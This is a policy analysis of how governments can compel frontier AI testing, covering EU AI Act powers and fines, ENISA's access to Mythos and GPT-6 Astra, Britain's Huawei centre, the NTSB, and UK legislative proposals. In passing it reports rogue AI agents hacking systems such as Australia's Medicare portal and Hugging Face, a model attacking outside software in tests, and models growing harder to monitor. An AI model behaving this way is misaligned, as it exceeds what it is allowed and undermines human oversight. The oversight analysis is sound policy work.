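Suppose an American developer sells a model in the EU and had worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year. The AI Office wants to know whether the model can help with serious cyberattacks, but the company doesn't want outsiders to examine the model. The Commission has not published a case like this, but the law sets out what could happen.

1. The AI Office asks for documents under Article 91 and finds them insufficient. It may then invite the company to a "structured dialogue" about its internal tests and safeguards.
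2. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, and decides to evaluate the model. The Commission issues a decision demanding access, which states the reasons, the type of access, the deadline and the possible fine.
3. The company refuses and the deadline passes.
4. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the Commission's file.
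5. The Commission fines the company. The maximum is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million.
6. The company challenges the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The €15 million alternative matters only for a developer with turnover below €500 million. The Commission could fine our developer much less than €600 million, because the fine has to be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the offence.

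Even the maximum fine might not deter a fast-growing company, because it is based on turnover from the previous financial year. If the developer's sales had since tripled to €60 billion a year, a €600 million fine would be 1% of its current annual sales, or less than four days' worth. The developer might pay that much to avoid delaying an important product or exposing a trade secret.

A ban would worry a foreign company more. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before opening proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. A flat refusal to allow testing might be evidence of an infringement, but the Commission would still have to show the risk of serious damage.

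Refusing a test could also make some later measures harder to impose. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concerns, but a refusal would prevent that evaluation. The article does not set this condition for withdrawing a model. The courts would probably have to decide whether a refusal alone would justify withdrawal.

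The EU still can't seize the model in California, but it can make refusal expensive, which is more than AISI can do.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

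Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

The AI Office headed the first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with an Article 91 request, even though the heading makes compliance sound optional.

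The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quoted an official who said that both companies had told the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before these became public. The official did not say how long before. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it internally. The EU's reporting duty may explain some of the difference, but the incidents also differed, and OpenAI had good reason to expect questions from Brussels about such a public attack.

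The two companies also gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and followed up with formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A power to demand information should help in cases like this, because AISI could only have asked for more documents, and the companies would have been free to refuse.

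In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were harder to monitor. AISI had warned of the same problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra, though there is no evidence that its findings prompted the question.

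By early December, no fine, corrective order or compulsory model evaluation under these powers had become public. *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP report in La Gazette France, said several companies had complied with the Commission's requests. The Commission did not name them or say what they had changed.

Four months is a short time for a regulator to collect evidence and punish a large company. But Uuk reports that an open letter from campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament had already urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories also worried that the strictest duties relied on what developers said about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power.

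The AI Office's legal right to examine model weights is of little use without staff who know what to look for, and the Office may have too few of them at present. In June only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The Commission can hire independent experts and was building its own secure testing facilities, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German news report.

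The public has also learned less from the AI Office than from AISI. Officials can use legal powers to obtain information without making it public, and the procedural rules require the Commission to protect business secrets. The office has published no known test results for a named frontier model. AISI published its first Mythos findings within six days of Anthropic's announcement.

### The five-month wait for Mythos

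Access to Mythos shows that a voluntary arrangement can work well for an institute that developers trust. AISI was testing the first version in April, when Anthropic was sharing it with only about 40 partner organisations. tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima* reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 May that officials had met Anthropic four or five times but had not reached concrete talks on access. OpenAI, by contrast, was offering access to its models without being pressed.

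In late May, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reported that the two still had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, a Romanian report based on CNBC, said the arrangement also needed approval from the US government, which had at first opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments. The American export order in June then interrupted the plan.

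On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the EU published the full terms of access, so outsiders don't know whether ENISA could examine the weights or test the model without its safeguards.

| Model | AISI | European Union |
|---|---|---|
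| First version of Mythos, April 2026 | Tested it that month | Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but no test is known |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Had it before release | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tested it before release | ENISA was testing it by 11 September |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No access | No access |

The French technology site BDM gives the date of ENISA's Astra test in *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so the EU was at most about a week behind the launch.

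The delay over Mythos doesn't prove that the EU's powers are useless, because the Commission couldn't enforce its right to test a model until August. From April to July it was negotiating much as AISI would have done. AISI also had a head start, because it had already tested several Anthropic models.

The new powers may have helped secure access at the end. In June, according to Agence Europe, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, pointed out that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the powers took effect. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after they took effect. But the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and there is no sign that it issued a formal demand. The timing may reflect the end of long negotiations, or the easing of the American restrictions, more than fear of a fine.

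### Models that never reach the EU market

The AI Act is weakest when a developer keeps a model out of the EU. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. Unless Anthropic also made the model available in the EU, it had not placed the model on the market there, and the AI Office probably had no right to demand access to it.

The Commission's authority over a model is less clear before its planned EU release than after the developer starts selling it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release. The early notification rule supports this to some extent, because the Commission may learn about a model while the company is still training it. But Article 92 contains no explicit right to test every model before launch, and Article 2 generally excludes research, testing and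 development before a model reaches the market.

This leaves a gap, because a company can keep its most dangerous model for internal use and that model can still attack a computer in Paris over the internet. The same gap would have applied to the OpenAI model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

The Commission thinks the AI Act can still apply in such cases. One of its officials said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported this explanation and noted that it could lead to the first court battles over the Act. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute the Commission's reading because of the Act's exclusion for research and testing.

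The lawyers' reading of the basic rule is more natural, because a model that attacks a company in Europe affects the market there, but its developer hasn't supplied it to anyone there. The Commission could point out, however, that Article 2 does not exclude testing in "real world conditions", and a company would have trouble arguing that breaking into someone else's server was a laboratory test. If the model was already on sale in the EU, the Commission could also rely on the developer's existing duties to control its risks.

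Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped write the Act, wanted to change the law to remove the doubt. According to La Gazette France, they said the exclusion left Europeans "at the mercy of these dangerous experiments". They also regretted that the EU had dropped plans to make AI companies liable for damage.

### Whether growth and trade weaken enforcement

The EU has softened some AI rules to help its economy. Its Omnibus law, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

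European officials worried that heavy regulation would leave the continent further behind the United States and China. *FT*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis, described the delay proposed in November 2025 as the first official admission that the Commission was having trouble applying its own law. The proposed delay fits Lindblom's argument that governments relax costly rules to attract investment.

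But the EU left the enforcement date for general-purpose models at 2 August 2026. This may be because the high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European businesses, while the rules for frontier models mainly affect a few American developers, so concern about growth was a much better reason to postpone the high-risk rules. Mythos and the hacking incidents may also have made it politically impossible to delay the rules for frontier models.

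Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The EU published the voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

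Meta faced no known penalty for not signing the code, but this is little evidence of weak enforcement because signing was voluntary. The company must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. Signing has a practical benefit, since the Commission has to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

xAI signed, but it is missing from AISI's published lists of partners. The prospect of binding rules may have persuaded it to accept safety commitments that it had little reason to make to Britain. We can't tell from the signature whether the company has kept them.

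American pressure could still make the Commission cautious. The Trump administration opposes regulation of the industry, and the EU has failed to win its support for a global agreement on AI. According to La Gazette France, Benifei wanted the Commission to guarantee the AI Office enough political support and operational independence. Officials have little reason to prepare a fine if they expect the Commission president to block it for the sake of a trade deal.

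So far there is no public evidence that trade concerns have stopped the Commission from acting on an AI Act case, and the EU has continued to punish American companies under other laws. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology platforms can use their power. By mid-September Google had changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its own services, according to etailment. The fine suggests that trade concerns alone do not prevent the Commission from enforcing its rules.

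Fining a company over search results is still less risky for the Commission than fining one over a frontier AI model. Google can't easily abandon its European search business, whereas a developer could launch its next model elsewhere first, and European companies would complain that their competitors already had it. The Commission's requests so far have mostly required companies to do paperwork. Whether it would fine a developer will be clearer when one refuses a demand that would delay an important release.

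### The four questions

1. Did the institute get the model? ENISA got Mythos 5 by agreement about three months after its release, and was testing GPT-6 Astra by September. It did not get Mythos 5.1. The AI Office has not publicly used its power to demand a model.
2. Could it publish what it found? The Commission can publish some information but must protect business secrets. It has released no known test results for a named frontier model.
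3. Did the company change anything because of it? Several companies answered the Commission's requests, but there is no documented change to a frontier model because of them.
4. Did refusal or inaction cost the company anything? No fine or corrective order under the rules for general-purpose models was known by early December 2026. A developer that refuses an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

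## Two older inspectors without power to punish: Britain's Huawei centre and the US transport safety board

The AI Office's powers are too new to show whether companies change their conduct when a government inspects them. Two other inspectors have much longer records, and neither could fine a company or ban its products. Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) examined the Chinese company's telecoms equipment from 2010. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated accidents since 1967. HCSEC resembles AISI more closely, because it tested a foreign company's products by agreement. The NTSB can't regulate anyone, but it can legally compel evidence.

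### A laboratory that Huawei owned

In 2005 BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, contracted with Huawei for routers and other equipment for its upgraded network. BT had told officials about Huawei's interest, but the officials did not tell ministers. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found "no justification" for keeping ministers uninformed, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

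Huawei opened the centre in November 2010. It was part of an arrangement to assure the government that the company's growing role in critical infrastructure posed no threat to national security, according to the UK Government's *HCSEC Report*. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre and employed its staff. Huawei also paid for it, according to the telecoms site Commsrisk, and agreed its budget each year.

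The committee doubted that such a centre could be independent. It wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, or, failing that, stronger oversight and a bigger government role in choosing them, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, refused to make the roughly 20 staff GCHQ employees. But he let the agency direct senior appointments, The Independent reported.

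Darroch's review also led to an oversight board, which began work in 2014. A GCHQ executive chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms companies. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* sets out its rules. Members worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if they disagreed. The government paid for a yearly audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers.

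The board reported each year to the national security adviser and published its reports. It could not punish Huawei, but its reports became very blunt, and all the members approved them, including the Huawei executive. Huawei's money evidently did not soften the reports, probably partly because of the clearance rules, the audit and GCHQ's control of senior posts.

### What the testers found

In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board was still satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced any risks to national security (*Annual Report 2017*), but a year later it could give only "limited assurance".

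One reason was that the testers could not prove they were examining the software used in British networks. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into the "binary" that runs on a machine. The centre read Huawei's source code, so it had to show that this code produced the binary the networks ran. It first tried in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters was sending only part of the code. The centre appears to have received the full code only from 2017.

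The Huawei centre had far deeper access than AI developers usually give outsiders, yet for years it could not confirm that what it tested matched what customers used. The Ada Lovelace Institute worries that the same gap could allow a "bait-and-switch" in AI testing, though there is no evidence that Huawei meant to deceive anyone.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and "no material progress" on the previous year's problems. Testers had compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The older software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security program, in four different versions. Huawei had cut the number of copies to six in the newer software, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to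 2006.

Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe commands for copying data in memory. In some places, the code redefined a safe command so that it ran the unsafe version. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that led the government's dealings with Huawei, did not think the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. A company can present even a scathing government report as an endorsement, as Huawei (2019) did when it responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors", or hidden ways in. That claim went too far, because the NCSC had only given its view of what caused the known defects, and testers who can't match the code to the product can't rule out a backdoor.

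### What Huawei promised and what it fixed

Huawei had been slow to accept some of this criticism. British officials first demanded in 2010 that the company better control its software versions and build tools. Huawei rejected a critical report by the centre in 2016, but the board later concluded that the faults the report described were real and present across Huawei's product lines.

In September 2018 the board asked for a plan to repair a single product, the 4G base station. Huawei's plan mainly described its existing processes. The company got another four weeks but made no substantive progress. It then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its engineering. The board welcomed the money but called it a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

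Huawei did better with specific faults, as the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* show.

| Problem | Position at the end of 2019 | Position at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards running an outdated operating system | 17% updated or replaced | Another 35% fixed; 23% had reached the end of their supported life; 25% remained |
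| Critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks | Patched, but Huawei had added a command that disabled other protections | All fixed, and some of the code rewritten |
| Matching source code to the installed software | Checked for eight product builds | Huawei had promised it for all new releases sold to British networks |
| Quality of Huawei's engineering | "Limited progress" | "No overall improvement" during the year |

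Work on the outdated boards took 18 months to begin. After that, Huawei and the telecoms companies kept to their plan, even during the pandemic. By 2020 Huawei was also fixing every vulnerability the centre reported.

Huawei therefore fixed the specific faults that testers found, but did much less to change the working practices that produced them. AISI's record on jailbreaks and release decisions looks similar so far, but the Huawei case is better documented because the board published a yearly account of what the company had and hadn't done.

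### Huawei's need for British customers

Huawei cooperated mainly because it wanted to sell to British telecoms companies, which could also buy from Ericsson and Nokia. The telecoms companies sat on the board and received the centre's findings directly, so Huawei could have lost orders by refusing to cooperate. British approval was probably valuable to Huawei in other countries too. In its 2019 response, Huawei quoted the head of the NCSC, who had called Britain's regime "arguably the toughest and most rigorous" of its kind.

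This leverage had limits. One telecoms company installed a Huawei text-messaging system even though the centre had found problems with it, and by 2018 had not upgraded to a version that the centre could evaluate. Companies with thousands of Huawei parts in their networks could not switch suppliers quickly, so they had to help manage the risks. In 2019 they took what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks from the fixed-line flaws.

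The British government was also seeking investment from Huawei while inspecting it, long before its deals with AI developers. In 2013, the year of Darroch's review, the company promised to invest and buy goods worth £1.3 billion in Britain, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*. There is no evidence that this influenced the review.

The agreement also came under strain in 2020, when a contractual dispute limited the NCSC's choice of products to test. The dispute was linked to uncertainty about a telecoms security law the government was preparing. The board insisted that the NCSC must be free to choose, but could report only that Huawei "understands" its position.

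### How the arrangement ended

In January 2020, after two damning reports on the centre's findings, the government still let Huawei stay in Britain's 5G networks. It barred the company from the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35%.

American sanctions changed that decision. The US government had restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019. A year later it tightened the rules to stop the company obtaining chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer give enough assurance about some of them. On 14 July 2020 the government said that telecoms companies must stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

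The board said it had no input into the 2020 decisions, but its reports may have mattered indirectly. The NCSC had been able to give even limited assurance only because, after years of testing, it understood the defects in the existing equipment fairly well. It could not say the same of redesigned products with unfamiliar parts. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), by the American law firm Skadden, also said that the 2019 findings bolstered US officials' concerns with "significant technical detail".

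The centre probably did not bring about the American sanctions, because Washington had its own reasons for them, including rivalry with China and Huawei's alleged dealings with Iran. British ministers were also under pressure from the Trump administration and from their own MPs. The centre's findings seem to have made removing Huawei easier to justify, but the sanctions explain why the government accepted Huawei in January and rejected it in July.

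The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so the American sanctions applied to it too and made some testing tools hard to get. Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it to a new company in November 2020. The sanctions' effect on the centre was a precedent of sorts for the White House's interference with AISI's access in 2026.

Ministers announced the removal before they had a dedicated law to enforce it. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 let them designate a supplier as a security risk and direct telecoms companies to limit or stop using its products. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 10% of its turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. In October 2022 the government designated Huawei and sent legally binding directions to 35 telecoms companies.

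The directions applied to Huawei's customers in Britain, so the government did not need to enforce anything in China. Huawei paid no fine under them, but it lost a market in Britain.

### What the NTSB can demand

The NTSB investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, water and pipelines. It can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline, but it can inspect wreckage, test parts and issue subpoenas, which are court-enforceable orders to produce documents or testify. It must publish its reports, but courts can't use them as evidence in claims for damages, which gives companies one less reason to resist an investigation.

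Companies usually take part in NTSB investigations as "parties", contributing engineers and technical knowledge. Boeing was a party to the investigation of a January 2024 accident in which a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. That June, the NTSB said the company had improperly given the press information about the case. It cut off Boeing's access to the investigators' findings and subpoenaed the company to appear at a hearing. Unlike AISI, the NTSB could exclude a company from an investigation and still demand evidence from it.

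The NTSB then makes recommendations. The transportation secretary has 90 days to answer those addressed to the department and must give reasons for refusing any. Companies have no such duty. In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the NTSB said it had heard nothing from Tesla for 881 days.

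In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger checks on drivers using its Autopilot system. The recall followed an investigation by the road safety regulator, which has the power to order recalls. The changes did not fully meet the NTSB's request, but they show that advice can achieve more when a regulator is also involved.

The NTSB has issued over 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and in recent years it has said that recipients adopt more than 80% of them, a high rate for a body that can't enforce them. But the NTSB itself judges whether a response is good enough, and it may accept a different solution from the one it proposed. An easy change to a manual also counts as much as an expensive redesign, and the rate doesn't show how long a recommendation took to adopt.

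One NTSB recommendation took half a century to carry out. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people, the board called for work on automatic systems that could stop a train when its driver made a mistake. Railways and their regulator long thought the technology too expensive. Congress made it compulsory on many lines in 2008, weeks after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it only at the end of 2020. By the NTSB's count, the technology could have prevented more than 150 accidents, which killed about 300 people.

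### What carries over to AI testing

Both inspectors criticised named companies in public and kept their access to evidence. The NTSB kept its access because the law guaranteed it, and the Huawei centre kept its access because Huawei might have lost its British customers if it had left the arrangement. AISI has neither protection. British businesses want the developers' models, so a developer can withhold one from AISI and still expect those businesses to ask for it.

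The US government wanted Britain to remove Huawei, so British ministers pleased their closest ally when they acted, but action against OpenAI or Anthropic could anger that ally.

Some of the board's methods would still work for AISI. It could list its recommendations to each developer every year and say which ones the developer had followed, much as the Huawei board did. This would need no new law, though developers might respond by giving AISI less access.

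The NTSB's method is harder to copy because it depends on accidents, which usually leave evidence in a known place. When the Singapore-flagged container ship Dali brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, investigators could board the ship in the harbour, although foreign companies owned and managed it. But after the Medicare break-in in Australia, the most useful records were on OpenAI's servers. Investigators might learn more from those records than from a flight recorder, but a foreign investigator would need the company's help to read them.

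Accident investigators also accept that some harm will happen before they can learn from it. Aviation can tolerate this because even a terrible crash is limited in scale. Safety institutes test models before release partly because they fear that the harm from an AI accident might not be limited in this way.

The biggest difference between the NTSB and AISI is that regulators can act on the dangers the NTSB investigates. The day after the Alaska Airlines accident, the aviation regulator grounded 171 aircraft of the same type. It later stopped Boeing from expanding production of the 737 MAX until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. The NTSB could concentrate on finding the cause because another body could keep the planes on the ground. No British regulator has a general power to stop the release of a model that AISI warns about.

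### The four questions

1. Did the institute get the model? The Huawei centre got the products by agreement, but appears to have received the full source code only from 2017. The NTSB can compel companies to hand over evidence.
2. Could it publish what it found? Yes. The Huawei board published detailed criticism with the company's own executive among its members, and the NTSB must publish its reports by law.
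3. Did the company change anything because of it? Huawei fixed many specific faults, but the board saw no overall improvement in its engineering during 2020. The NTSB says recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, though some take decades.
4. Did refusal or inaction cost the company anything? Huawei's slow repairs damaged its reputation, but it lost its place in British 5G networks only after the American sanctions. A company can ignore the NTSB's advice without penalty unless a regulator or Congress acts on it.

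## Proposals to make testing compulsory, and whether they can reach foreign companies

No British regulator can stop the release of a frontier model, but in the autumn of 2026 ministers and MPs both proposed new legal powers over AI. The government added a clause about AI agents to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. A committee of MPs wanted a regulator that could delay or ban a model. The government's clause is much closer to becoming law, but it would probably do much less for AISI.

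### The clause in the cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 rules that require hospitals, energy networks, water companies and other essential services to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends those rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "designated critical suppliers" to essential services, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the Bill's scope was "tight" because it concentrated on services whose failure could endanger lives (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*).

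It was unclear whether the Bill covered AI models. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of its definitions, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). She wanted to find out whether the definition already included chatbots and the language models behind them.

On 12 October Narayan promised amendments on AI agents that escape human control. He said they would cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" and ensure that serious incidents could be properly reviewed, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim was to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to prevent more of them. Ministers would consult industry and set the details through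 secondary legislation, which is made under powers in an Act.

The key words in the clause appear to be "loss of oversight or control". In *Cyber security*, an opinion column for LBC, Jack Miller of the technology company HelmGuard writes that the government could gather information when an AI agent causes an incident through such a loss. He objects that companies would still report near misses voluntarily, if at all, although Narayan had promised to cover them. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

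Others thought the clause went much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make the companies run their own tests, and punish those that refused. She wrote that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier. She also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes.

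Smith's route to a foreign developer is plausible if the developer sells directly to an essential service. But by the time an energy company uses a model, the developer has usually released it, so this route would come too late for a pre-release test. It would also be hard to use against a Chinese company that published a model's weights and has no contract or office in Britain.

The government's own descriptions are about investigating incidents, which is closer to the work of the US National Transportation Safety Board than to AISI's. Smith could still prove right if ministers write broad secondary legislation.

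The Bill has two levels of fines, according to BCLP's *meeting the cyber security challenge*. The lower maximum is £10 million or 2% of turnover, and the higher is £17 million or 4%, whichever is greater. It isn't clear how the fines would apply to an AI developer under the new clause.

If an American developer's agent broke into a British hospital's network, the hospital would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, and the government could start gathering information about the cause. But officials would have to ask the developer for its records, as officials did after the Medicare break-in in Australia, unless the secondary legislation required the developer to hand them over.

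The House of Lords added the clause to the Bill and MPs then debated it, but the Bill had not become law by the start of December. By then a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. The Bill's new rules would not have covered the department. According to 10 Downing Street, the government promised only to review whether to extend them to government services.

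### Stronger powers from peers and backbenchers

According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, prompted partly by the attack on Hugging Face. The government's account of its own clause shows no sign that it took up the idea. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules, but the government rejected a single regulator.

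Earlier in the year, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who also wanted to ban superintelligence, had proposed a "kill switch" amendment in the Commons. It would have let a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in it, in a catastrophic emergency. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, but could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment and the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

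Sobel's proposed power would have applied to data centres in Britain. British customers and anyone attacking them can use a model that runs in Texas, so turning off a British data centre might achieve nothing. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, which backed the amendment, argued more narrowly that Britain should at least be able to stop an AI threat to national security on its own soil.

In September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. These powers could keep a dangerous foreign model off the British market, but the published descriptions of the October clause do not include them.

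### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went much further than the government's clause in a report published on 18 November. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but said that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety. It listed ten gaps in Britain's protection.

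| Stage | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Setting limits | No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds |
| Before release | No legal power to get access to models; no independent check of safety claims; weak controls on training, containment and internal use; no duty to produce safety evidence; too few safeguards for releases that a company cannot reverse |
| When something goes wrong | No compulsory incident reports; no power to restrict or halt a model; weak liability and redress; weak protection for whistleblowers |

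The MPs had heard developers promise not to release unsafe models. But each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether its models met that threshold, according to SCL, a technology law publisher. Former employees also described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that could stop staff from raising concerns. Whistleblowers would be especially useful to a foreign regulator, which can't easily find out what happens inside a company in San Francisco. But protecting them there through British law might be difficult.

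The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give outside testers meaningful access. A significant change to a model would trigger a new assessment, which would make it harder for a company to have one version tested and sell another.

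Under this system, the regulator could have delayed GPT-6 Astra's British launch when AISI found that the model sometimes attacked outside software in simulation. Whether it should have done so would depend on limits that ministers had set in advance. They would have had to decide how often a model may attack outside software in a test, and how much credit to give a company for safeguards that AISI had switched off.

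The committee noted that the most advanced models come mostly from American and Chinese companies "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". This understates Britain's power over models sold there, but the regulator would struggle to use the proposed power to pause training in California. It could more easily stop a training run by Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but that might encourage the company to move its riskiest work abroad.

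The government does not have to accept the committee's recommendations. It normally replies to such reports within two months. Even if it agreed, a bill introduced in the next session would take months to pass.

### What Burnham proposed

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He had received AISI's letter the day before. According to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*, AISI wrote that companies were already using AI to help build their next models, and that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually develop more capable versions of itself without people.

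IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described AISI's evidence that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself, which had once doubled every eight months, was doubling in under five months by February 2026. The strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These figures measure hacking ability, so they are only indirect evidence that AI could soon improve itself.

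Burnham called for an international agreement on four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. He hoped that the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, would adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact".

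Few of the British proposals would create legal duties.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's clause on AI agents | Its reach over AI developers is disputed | Before Parliament |
| Committee's AI Safety and Security Bill | Developers of designated high-risk systems | A recommendation |
| Burnham's call for transparency | Nobody | A public request to companies |
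| International standards from AISI | Nobody, unless governments or companies adopt them | Due before the next G20 meeting, in Miami |
| Manchester Compact | Probably nobody in law, because G20 declarations are political promises | Planned for 2027 |

The guardrail about independent experts comes closest to compulsory testing, but Burnham did not say that a company would have to give them access. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so either could weaken the text or block it. The committee also wanted ministers to assess a treaty. A treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, and those states would still need their own laws to impose duties on companies.

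Burnham's firmest commitments were domestic. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. That may help explain why his plans for companies were still thin.

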